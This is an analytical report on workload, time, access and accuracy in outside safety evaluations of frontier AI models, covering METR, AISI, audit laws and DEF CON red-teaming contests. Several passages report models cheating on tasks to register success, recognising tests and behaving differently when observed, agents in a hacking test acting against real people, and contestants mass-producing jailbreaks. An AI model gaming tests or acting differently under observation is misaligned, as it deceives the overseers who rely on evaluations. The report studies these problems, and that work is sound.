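Cooling-off periods would make evaluators more independent but harder to recruit. If METR hired an engineer from Anthropic and had to keep them off Anthropic's models for a year, the engineer could still assess OpenAI's models. If the rule covered all frontier work, METR would be paying the engineer for a year without relieving the shortage of evaluators. A ban limited to the former employer's models looks like the better compromise while specialists are so scarce.

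Brundage and colleagues also suggest stretching the supply by having auditors that lack some expertise subcontract the work or form consortia. A specialist in biological weapons, for example, could then serve several auditors. They want legal protection for good-faith safety research and auditing, which would make the work less risky for small organisations. Several contributors to the proposal are from METR, Apollo and Transluce, which could all gain from a larger market, although the listed authors do not necessarily endorse every recommendation.

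Who should qualify is also a political question. According to Curi, some White House officials and AI executives think the existing evaluators are too close to the leading companies. Other candidates include contractors such as Booz Allen, which already evaluates AI systems for clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, complains that many evaluations measure only performance and omit matters such as how often a model writes insecure software. Large contractors could add staff quickly, but if Syphard is right, experience in ordinary AI testing may only partly prepare them for safety work.

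Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. The pool of reviewers would then include all the qualified people the industry employs, and it would grow with the industry, as the pool of peer reviewers does when conferences require authors to review. But the reviewers would be judging their employers' competitors, and Curi notes that some people think the rivalry makes the idea unlikely to work.

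### People who contribute without control

Some people contribute to evaluations but cannot run one themselves. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) covers 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and three joint tests by an international network of government AI safety institutes. In a 2025 test of AI agents, Kenyan researchers designed tasks about fraud and impersonation, translated data into Kiswahili and helped analyse the cybersecurity results. Singapore and Britain led the test, and there is no record of Kenya running any of the models.

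The Kenyan researchers were credited as co-authors of the resulting report, so their work did not go entirely unrewarded, but they did not control the infrastructure. Adan and colleagues count computing power, data, funding and access to models as infrastructure. In the African projects, evaluators who designed the tests but did not control the infrastructure were at most partially independent. Adan and colleagues also cite a United Nations estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have enough computing power for their work.

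This limits how much new contributors can relieve the established evaluators. A researcher in Nairobi who designs good tests adds to the field's expertise, but someone in London or Singapore may still have to run them. Paying for computing power and securing access to models could let some of these contributors run evaluations themselves, perhaps sooner than a new recruit could learn as much about local languages and frauds.

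Adan and colleagues also distinguish between grants and free credits from a model provider. They count a grant as under the evaluator's control while it lasts, because the model provider can't withdraw it at will. They count credits as only partly under the evaluator's control. By that standard, METR's donations are secure for their term, but the free tokens it gets from the companies it evaluates are not.

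## Testing time, workload and accuracy in frontier evaluations

Some people who test frontier models complain that they don't get enough time. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers were getting days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. They often shared one connection to the model with other testers and reached its rate limit before they could finish a large evaluation. The computing costs of harder security tests were also becoming prohibitive.

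This is direct evidence of strain, but not necessarily of overload. A journal referee is overloaded when too many papers arrive, whereas an evaluator with four days to test a model is short of time even with no other models to test. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that the short windows, limited connections and expensive tests all seemed to follow from companies giving access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side". If Chan is right, hiring more staff might not get an evaluator more time with a model.

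### What evaluators disclose about time and access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside evaluators get anywhere from no time before release to more than 20 working days. They often have only black-box access, which lets them send prompts and read the answers but not examine the model's internal workings. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means.

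METR's access to models has varied across its recent work. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release through an ordinary API, using a questionnaire and an interview to fill in some of the background. For its first Frontier Risk Report, summarised in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It then spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts that project's staffing at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people.

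A dash marks a missing figure.

| Subject | Evaluator | Time | Access | Evaluator's stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2025 | Apollo Research and AISI (Charnock and colleagues) | Less than a week | — | — |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 2025 | METR | — | The model, its written-out reasoning and assurances from OpenAI | Low risk if trends hold, but a break in the trend is possible |
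| Internal models at four companies, 2026 | METR | — | The models and non-public information | A limit on present risk, without the caveats of earlier projects |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, 2026 | METR | — | The model, a questionnaire and an interview | Uncertain, but full automation of AI research is unlikely |
| AI research at Anthropic, 2026 | METR (Bot Mutiny) | Eleven weeks | Internal data and about 15 interviews | High uncertainty: about twice the old pace, but 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising |

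The figures here are too few to show how testing time relates to accuracy. Stated confidence is also a poor substitute for accuracy, because evaluators with more time and access tend to take on harder questions. The eleven-week project ended with one of the widest ranges in the table, while a four-day test can produce a confident answer to a narrow question.

### Short tests mostly miss things

Hurried tests for a dangerous ability mostly err by missing it, whereas errors in the peer-review model are symmetric. If an AI model breaks into a computer once, the evaluator knows that it can, but after failed attempts the evaluator can't rule out that it would succeed in further ones.

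Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in one attempt out of ten. Thirty attempts have a 96% chance of producing at least one success, ten have a 65% chance, and three have a 27% chance. An evaluator with time for only three attempts will therefore usually report that the model can't do the task.

Short tests also add some random error in both directions. If a model's true success rate is 50%, an estimate from ten attempts has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, and forty attempts reduce that to about 8. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators with more time can also avoid false alarms by rerunning tests and fixing mistakes in them. But for rare and dangerous abilities, short tests mainly make the model look safer than it is.

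METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives some evidence of how much a small computing budget hides. METR gives a model software tasks that people have also done and estimates its 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model has an even chance of completing. The model was allowed up to 32 million tokens for each attempt, METR's largest budget up to then, and its estimated horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes. It made productive use of the budget, but the gain beyond 5 million tokens was modest, so a test with less than a sixth of the budget would have reached nearly the same result.

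That is mildly reassuring about tight budgets, though a budget that is enough for a three-hour task could be far too small for one that takes a person three weeks. Even at this scale, a rate limit can slow testing. One attempt at each of METR's 170 tasks could use up to 5.4 billion tokens. If a shared connection carried a million tokens a minute, that would take nearly four days, which is all the time some testers get. With a cap of 5 million tokens per attempt, it would take about 14 hours.

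The scaffold, the program that lets an AI agent run commands and keeps track of its work, made a bigger difference than the last 27 million tokens. The horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's own scaffold, but METR estimated that it was under an hour with OpenAI's Codex scaffold. The comparison is rough because METR couldn't run both on exactly the same tasks. Still, an evaluator with no time to build or adapt a scaffold might have understated this model's ability almost threefold. Building a scaffold takes skilled labour, but an evaluator can reuse it on later models.

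A bias with a known direction is easier to handle than random noise, because evaluators can leave a margin for it. METR used deliberately pessimistic assumptions to project the model's time horizon six months ahead and got 13 hours 25 minutes. It considered catastrophic risk unlikely below 20 hours. If the test had understated the model's ability by a third, the corrected projection would only just have reached 20 hours.

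A margin can also run out faster than expected. METR predicted in that report that agents on the existing trend would probably still fail more than half the time at tasks such as rebuilding a Flash video game without its source code. By June 2026, it reported that agents could recreate complex programs without the source code, including some that would take a person weeks. Such work is easier than most tasks of the same length because an agent can check its own progress with little effort. Even so, the comparison suggests evaluators should not rely on an earlier margin to make up for a short test.

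### Overload can mean fewer tests

Independent evaluators can skip some models, unlike patent examiners, who have to decide every application and so rush when too many arrive. METR warns on its public results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that limited capacity may delay its measurements for some time after a release or lead it to skip the release entirely. In this case, heavy demand reduces the number of tests but doesn't necessarily make each one less accurate.

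Whether skipping is the right response depends on what people do with the results. Suppose twenty models all have a dangerous ability, and an evaluator has enough staff for ten full tests or twenty half-length ones. A full test finds the ability 80% of the time. If the two halves of a full test are independent searches, a half-length test finds it 55% of the time. On average, ten full tests would find the ability in eight models, and twenty half-length tests would find it in eleven.

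Short tests therefore find more dangerous abilities in total, but a clean result is less reassuring. If one model in five has the ability, a model that passes a full test still has about a 5% chance of having it, compared with 10% after a half-length test. An evaluator that mainly aims to raise alarms should spend less staff time on each model than one whose clean results people will rely on.

METR's written reviews don't look rushed. METR (2026) criticised the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR thought a staff survey in the report was too small and badly framed. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", a detail that a tired reviewer could easily overlook.

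The review came out in May, three months after the report. On Anthropic's original evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. The delay made the review better informed, but the model was already in use. Whatever causes the delay, an accurate review can still come too late to help decide whether to release a model.

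Testing capacity can also shrink for reasons unrelated to demand. In August 2026 the British institute, AISI, reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had taken action against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and assigned several teams to tightening security. AISI resumed most evaluations around the end of September. It now monitors them as they run, which will probably make each test more expensive.

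Deeper access brings more work too. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that giving auditors a million documents is as useless as giving them none, and that they mainly need access to people. He also thinks an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team. By that standard, an evaluator with plenty of time but no expert in training data would still lack necessary expertise.

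METR says in its progress report that periodic risk assessments of a whole company look much more promising for judging the risks of misaligned AI than assessments of one model at release. This change would also make METR's workload more predictable. If it examined a company twice a year, a rush of new models would add work to each assessment, but each release would not bring its own deadline. The assessments would also cover models that the company uses only internally.

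### Tests that models have outgrown

An evaluation can be inaccurate even with ample time if the test no longer suits the model. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of METR's capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks to its suite and more tasks that depend on judgement.

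In one new task, models designed AI evaluations, which METR researchers then scored. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, although METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

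More staff would help here, because someone has to write new tasks and find people to attempt them. If a task takes a person 200 hours, timing three people takes about 15 weeks of full-time work in total. Open-ended tasks add to the load because a researcher has to read and judge a proposed evaluation, whereas a computer can check whether a program runs. Evaluators who used to score tests automatically may therefore depend much more on their staff's time, and overload would then do more damage than it does now.

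Harder security tests can also require more than staff time. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a version of a popular test that used serious, unpublished software flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

Measurements of human performance are another source of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data without assuming that the time each task takes a person is known exactly. The margins of error on models' horizons widened by 14%, and accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The horizons' doubling rate changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. So METR's trend is more reliable than its figure for any one model, however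 busy its staff were when they tested it.

### Models that cheat or suspect a test

Models also cheat, for example by making a failed task register as a success. Undetected cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, the opposite of the error from a short test. When METR counted cheating as success, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon rose from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes. Some tasks had faults that worked against the model, and leaving out seven of them gave a horizon of 3 hours 28 minutes. Neither change affected METR's conclusion about risk.

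METR used another AI model to flag attempts that looked like cheating, and rescored clear cases by hand. An overloaded evaluator might skip this work, leaving some scores too high. Hurried staff might also overlook a model's hidden abilities, leaving other scores too low. These errors may partly cancel out in an average score, but not in a judgement about a specific danger.

Staff can do less about a model that can detect a test. Chan told Axios that models are starting to learn when they are being evaluated, which leaves testers to work out how those models would behave outside the test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) notes that developers can't yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended, so people need to be able to track what the agents do. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical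 report behind that article, concludes that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than expected.

A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave well when it thinks it is unobserved. If it is just as suspicious in ordinary use, it has similar reasons to behave well in both settings, and the test results should carry over fairly well. The worrying case is a model that can distinguish tests from ordinary use, because its good behaviour in a test is then weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

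Some evidence suggests that models adjust to their audience. Krywko reports that Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who they appeared to be talking to. When they appeared to be talking to AI lab employees, the models tended to give more cautious answers and to reason at greater length and more critically, though the effects were small on average. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person, but newer models' reasoning no longer does.

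Chiodo wants to sample how models behave when they don't detect that they're being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random sampling doesn't let people anticipate new problems, and says the field doesn't really know how to solve this one. More researchers might eventually find a method, but giving today's testers another three weeks to run the same tests would mostly measure more precisely how the model behaves in tests.

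### Evidence that the public can't see

METR did not have a short window or shallow access for its work at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what Anthropic shared, including data on training, computing power, the scores of unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025.

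Much of the uncertainty came from choices in the analysis. One index of model scores gave a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. That could mean Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Working longer hours wouldn't show which explanation is right unless it produced new data.

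According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers outside Anthropic can't see it. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

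The redactions make METR's judgement much harder for anyone else to check, though they didn't make it less accurate. Even if METR had ten times as many staff, the public would be left with the same gaps. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since details of how to speed up AI research would be useful to its competitors. A regulator with the right to read the full version could reduce the problem without publishing those details.

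Redaction can also hide uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. A reader of the public version would reasonably have been more confident than Anthropic was that the speed-up was below two.

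In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could make that judgement because it had seen the private version, so in this case access improved accuracy more than extra staff could have.

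### Separating workload from everything else

Nobody has yet shown that busier AI evaluators make more mistakes. Evaluators could begin to find out by recording, for each evaluation, the days of access, the staff hours, the tokens used, the number of other evaluations the team was working on, and any dangerous ability discovered later. They already know most of this and could publish it without revealing a developer's secrets.

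The number of other evaluations under way is a more useful measure of workload than the hours spent on each model. Evaluators probably spend longest on the models that worry them most, so comparing hours with mistakes would mislead. If Google happens to release a model in the same week as OpenAI, evaluators testing both have less time for OpenAI's model, regardless of how hard it is to test. If they miss more problems in crowded weeks than in quiet ones, with the same access and computing budget, workload is the likely cause.

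Frontier releases are too rare for that comparison to give a quick answer, but researchers could run a much larger trial by planting faults in smaller models. They would vary staff hours and token budgets separately, giving some teams many hours and few tokens and others the reverse. The trial would need about 160 tests in all to distinguish reliably between teams that find 80% of the faults and teams that find 60%. If extra hours helped even when the token budget stayed the same, hiring would improve accuracy. If only extra tokens helped, evaluators would do better to press developers for a faster connection.

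## How developers respond to weak or missing evaluation

When overloaded evaluators miss something, their load grows only if developers respond by putting forward more models, or riskier ones. There is little sign of that so far. Developers release models mainly to keep up with one another, many models have no known outside evaluation, and evaluators' findings rarely lead to a publicly visible change.

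### Why there are more models to test

Frontier language model releases from ten major companies quadrupled between 2023 and 2025, according to Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026). The figures are rough because software compiled them from an unofficial tracker.

| Period | Releases | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21 | 17.4 days |
| 2024 | 55 | 6.6 days |
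| 2025 | 84 | 4.3 days |
| 2026, to July 31 | 55 | 3.9 days |

At that pace, 2026 would end with about 94 releases, 12% more than 2025, which is much slower growth than before.

Counts also depend heavily on what qualifies as a release. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis found 857 releases since 2021 from nine Chinese companies alone. *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, includes only flagship models. It lists 14 from Anthropic and OpenAI and at least 28 from ten Chinese companies between the start of 2026 and September 22, or about one every six days. Four Chinese companies released flagships in the week before the Lunar New Year, and four did so within five days in April. Such clusters would strain an evaluator with a fixed staff more than the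 average suggests.

Competition explains much of the pace of releases. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released several cheaper models within weeks of each other, and the newsletter Last Week in AI (2026) described pricing and safety features as the main selling points. AI also does a growing share of the work of building models. 新智元 attributes the faster releases to this and puts Anthropic's average gap between models at 46 days in the first half of 2026 and 26 days since then.

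The September releases came while AISI had paused its highest-risk hacking tests, which is roughly what the overload loop predicts. But the developers had probably begun work on those models before the pause, and Anthropic doesn't seem to have used the pause to release a riskier model, since its Claude Opus 5.5 hands cybersecurity requests to a weaker one.

Pledges create demand for testing, whatever its quality. By December 2025, twenty companies had joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which began at a summit in Seoul in 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve that had published policies on how they evaluate models for severe risks. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that in September 2026 leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body to test advanced models before release.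 The White House had its own plan to vet frontier models before their wide release. Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that this plan could slow the race.

### How many models had an outside test

SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 31 of the 857 Chinese releases, and nine of those had results at or before launch. So at most nine launched with disclosed results from an outside evaluator, though the companies may have run tests privately.

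The closest thing to an industry-wide count is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. The index examined one flagship model from each of nine companies, using evidence available by June 3, 2026.

| Model | Outside testers before release |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | AISI |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | AISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular |
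| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, Scale AI, Handshake AI and three others |
| Grok 4.1, DeepSeek V4, GLM 5, Qwen 3.5 Max, Mistral Large 3 | None named |

Z.ai, which makes GLM 5, confirmed that it had commissioned no such tests. The other four companies in the last row may have had tests they didn't mention. None of the nine companies mentioned an independent check of its own dangerous-capability tests for these models.

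The same few testers appear repeatedly, and Apollo worked on three of the four models. If the other five companies also began using outside testers, the number of flagship models to test would more than double, even if evaluators' accuracy did not change.

### What companies do with the findings

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, looks for public evidence that companies act on what outsiders find. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They sorted the findings by severity and by whether the company had responded.

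| Category | Findings |
|---|---|
| All findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that may pose a hazard under developers' own safety frameworks | 211 |
| Findings that met preset criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings with a specific and proportionate company response | 25 |

A response counted only if the company publicly described a specific remedy, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and credited the finding that prompted it. The other 154 findings, or 86%, had no such response. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one of those cases involved binding action.

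The 86% probably overstates how often companies do nothing. A company that quietly fixes a weakness looks the same in this study as one that ignores it, and companies had little time to respond to findings from the summer of 2026. Even if companies had quietly acted on half of the 154, they would still have ignored 43% of the significant-risk findings.

An evaluator's errors can affect a developer's plans only as much as its findings do, so the overload loop is weaker when findings rarely stop releases. Suppose an adverse finding stops a release one time in ten. An evaluator that catches 80% of dangerous models then stops 8% of them. If overload halves the catch rate, the evaluator stops 4%. That drop is unlikely to lead a developer to build an extra model. If every adverse finding stopped a release, the share stopped would fall from 80% to 40%, which might well change the developer's decision.

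External tests also come late. OpenAI's external tests of GPT-5.5 finished after the model was in broad use inside the company, and the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) recorded the same order the previous November. Meta's testers finished before broad internal use, but both OpenAI and Meta had already built their models. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a post on the forum LessWrong, expresses doubt even about companies' own tests and about whether the results do much to change decisions on training or release.

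Governments have had more effect. In June 2026, within days of Fable 5's public release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend it, citing national security. OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners because the government wanted time to assess its capabilities, then released it to the public on July 9, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). These cases show that an assessment can delay a release when a government insists on it, but not that anyone built more or fewer models as a result.

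### A lucky pass, a worthless pass or a lenient evaluator

A developer that knows its evaluator is unreliable could respond in at least three ways, and only one of them would close the loop.

| Response | Effect on total load | Evidence for it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submit more models, hoping for a lucky pass | Rises | Grant applicants do this | Evaluators of AI models rarely issue a pass |
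| Submit fewer, because the result is worth less | Falls | Five of nine flagships had no named outside testers | Developers gave evaluators more access in autumn 2026 |
| Choose a more lenient evaluator | About the same | Developers largely choose who tests and what they publish | Opportunity doesn't show how often it happens |

The hope of passing an evaluation by luck matters only if developers have models they would otherwise hold back. They sometimes do hold models back, as when Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a system that could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own. But Anthropic did so because it had found the model dangerous, and a careless outside evaluator wouldn't have made it less dangerous to release.

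Companies that don't mention outside testers also release models about as often as companies that use them. Keenable's count, which goes back to 2018, lists 32 releases for Mistral and 21 for DeepSeek, which are in the first group, and 27 for Anthropic and 26 for Google, which are in the second. If companies were releasing models in the hope of passing an evaluation by luck, those that don't seek a pass should have less reason to release so many.

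Developers may nevertheless be accepting more risk. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approach dangerous thresholds. Some made their new pledges depend on what competitors do, which suggests that competition is enough to explain the change without the overload loop.

There is also little evidence that unreliable evaluation reduces demand for it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that only some companies let outsiders evaluate their models before release. The rest may think the results would be worth little, but they could equally be avoiding the cost, the delay or the chance of bad news. The largest developers gave evaluators more access in autumn 2026, just after testers had complained publicly about having too little time. The Hugging Face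 break-in and pressure from Washington probably did more to create that demand than any improvement in testing.

Choosing a lenient evaluator seems the most plausible of the three. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes developers as largely controlling what gets tested, who tests it, who pays and which results become public. According to the Future of Life Institute, developers also have a motive, because choosing easy test conditions can help them avoid costly delays. But neither source shows a developer rejecting a strict evaluator for a lenient one, and a developer that controls which results are published may not need to. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both have the final say over what their own model documentation reports about outside tests.

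Suppose one evaluator finds a hidden danger 80% of the time and another finds it 40% of the time. Developers who chose between them at random would get dangerous models past evaluation 40% of the time on average. Developers who always chose the weaker one would get them past 60% of the time. The total number of evaluations would be the same, so accuracy would fall without any overload. The stronger evaluator might have idle staff, and giving it money to hire more wouldn't help.

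### Duties that add to the load

On July 6, 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). California and New York require companies to publish safety information but not to hire an auditor, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

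The audits begin on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The developer chooses and pays the auditor but can't tie payment to the outcome, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor gets unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law and must state whether the developer substantially complied. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

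Because the duty applies to companies, a developer needs one audit a year whether it releases one model or eight. The audit would be bigger with eight models, but how careful the auditor is would not change the number of audits. A developer could still benefit from a mistaken finding of compliance, which gives it a reason to look for a lenient auditor. The rules on payment only partly remove that incentive, since an auditor may want to be hired again the next year.

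The law does less to require outside tests of individual models. Before releasing a new model, a developer must say how much outside evaluators were involved, but it can comply by saying that they weren't involved.

Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice agree to have qualified independent evaluators assess their most capable models, and to give those evaluators enough access, information, time and computing power. Following the code is one way to meet the EU AI Act's obligations for such models, according to *AI Act Documents* on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

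The requirement for external evaluation exempts models that are comparably safe to one already shown to be safe, and developers that can't find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. The exemption for similar models saves evaluators work, but it can spread their mistakes. If an evaluator misses a danger in one model and the developer then releases three similar ones, the same danger may go undetected in all four.

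The exemption for unavailable evaluators lets a developer release its model without an outside test when every evaluator is busy, so the queue doesn't grow. This prevents a runaway loop, but it removes the check when evaluators are scarcest. The exemption could also tempt developers to search half-heartedly for an evaluator, so regulators would need to define "reasonable efforts" strictly.

How much work such duties create depends on which models they cover. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed the EU AI Act's computing threshold by the end of 2028, with more added each year than the last. If the law covered only models trained with at least a tenth of the computing power of the largest training run to date, it would cover about 14 to 16 a year. If each evaluation took one person three months, 15 models a year would require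 about four full-time evaluators, and 100 would require 25.

A law that required developers to pass an evaluation to get a licence could create the incentive that the overload loop currently lacks. If the licence were worth far more than the cost of applying, developers would have a financial reason, as patent applicants do, to submit models they expect to fail an accurate test, because overloaded evaluators might pass some by mistake.

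### The case for mandatory audits and the doubts about them

One argument for making external evaluation mandatory is that some companies name no outside testers, and under a voluntary system the developer with the most to hide can decline. The Future of Life Institute argues that without outside testers, regulators, investors and the public have to trust companies' claims about themselves, with little detail about their methods. A legal right of access would also help evaluators who now have to stay on good terms with developers, and the predictable demand created by a mandate would make it easier for evaluators to hire.

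The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from self-reporting to independent verification. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading developers, is more cautious. Its *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) recommends outside assessment "where appropriate", as a complement to companies' own teams.

Critics worry that an audit may reassure people without testing anything. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the Illinois audits compliance audits. They mainly check whether a developer has done what its own safety framework requires. If a framework promises suitable tests for biological risks, an auditor could confirm that the tests took place even if they were too easy to reveal a danger. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating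 AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that new laws increasingly use these frameworks to hold companies to account. But the Future of Life Institute finds that some frameworks lack numerical thresholds or clear rules about who decides.

*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the digital-rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Narrow AI safety audits could fail in the same way. The Illinois law is at least broader than the outside pre-release tests that *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) criticises. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the frameworks it requires must cover developers' internal use of their models.

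*Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* raises a more basic objection, that evaluation lets companies carry on until someone else proves a model is dangerous. Requiring developers to prove safety first would answer this objection, but it would also make a mistaken pass much more valuable to them. Short tests mostly err by missing dangers, so regulators would need to fund enough evaluators before treating a clean result as permission to release.

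Compliance audits still seem worthwhile, as long as nobody mistakes them for safety tests. They can reveal when a company has broken a precise promise, and they give companies a reason to keep their records in order. Casper and colleagues recommend formally requiring companies to respond to findings, fix the problems and let someone verify the fixes, as in industries such as drugs and transport. An evaluator that found more problems would then need more staff to check the fixes.

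## Testing that does rely on volunteers and prize-seekers

Some testing of AI systems depends on people who work unpaid or for the chance of a prize. But prizes usually go to people who submit findings, not to those who check them. So, unlike paying referees, offering prizes can bring in more reports without adding anyone to read them.

| Case | Who submits | Who judges | Who gets money |
|---|---|---|---|
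| DEF CON contest, 2024 | Hackers at a conference | Staff of the developer and a safety research body, with some volunteers | Winning hackers |
| LMArena leaderboard | AI developers | Members of the public | Nobody for judging |
| curl's bug bounty, 2019–2026 | Security researchers and hobbyists | A seven-person team, mostly part-time | Successful reporters, plus a share for the project |
| Unsolicited reports of AI flaws | Researchers and users | Developers, security bodies and incident databases | Reporters, in some schemes |

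### Two contests at DEF CON

At the 2023 DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas, 2,244 people tried to make language models from eight developers misbehave, for example by revealing credit card details. Each had a 50-minute slot, according to TechRepublic's *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities*. That adds up to about 1,870 hours of testing over a long weekend, close to a working year for one person. CyberScoop reported at the time that no industry existed to carry out such tests at scale.

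The participants produced 17,469 conversations. Reading them all at two minutes each would take one person nearly 15 weeks of full-time work. Even a well-organised crowd can therefore produce far more material than a small panel could read closely.

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2024 contest, in which 495 participants looked for flaws in OLMo, a language model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. A flaw meant behaviour that contradicted the model's documentation, and participants had to show that it was systematic rather than a single bad answer. They filed 200 reports over two days and won $7,400 of the $10,000 on offer.

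If the judges worked eight hours a day, they received a new report every five minutes on average. McGregor and colleagues call each decision a "mini-peer review". The panel checked reports in stages and gave a full review only to those that passed the quicker checks. It returned most reports to participants at the first stage, usually because they showed another example of a known weakness. McGregor and colleagues give no figure for a backlog and didn't measure the panel's error rate, so the contest can't show whether the pace made judging less accurate.

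Prizes can change the load quickly. During the first day, the panel added a $50 prize for interesting single prompts to the $500 prize for systematic flaws, to keep participants motivated. Participants then began to mass-produce jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and at the end of the day the panel stopped paying $50 for them.

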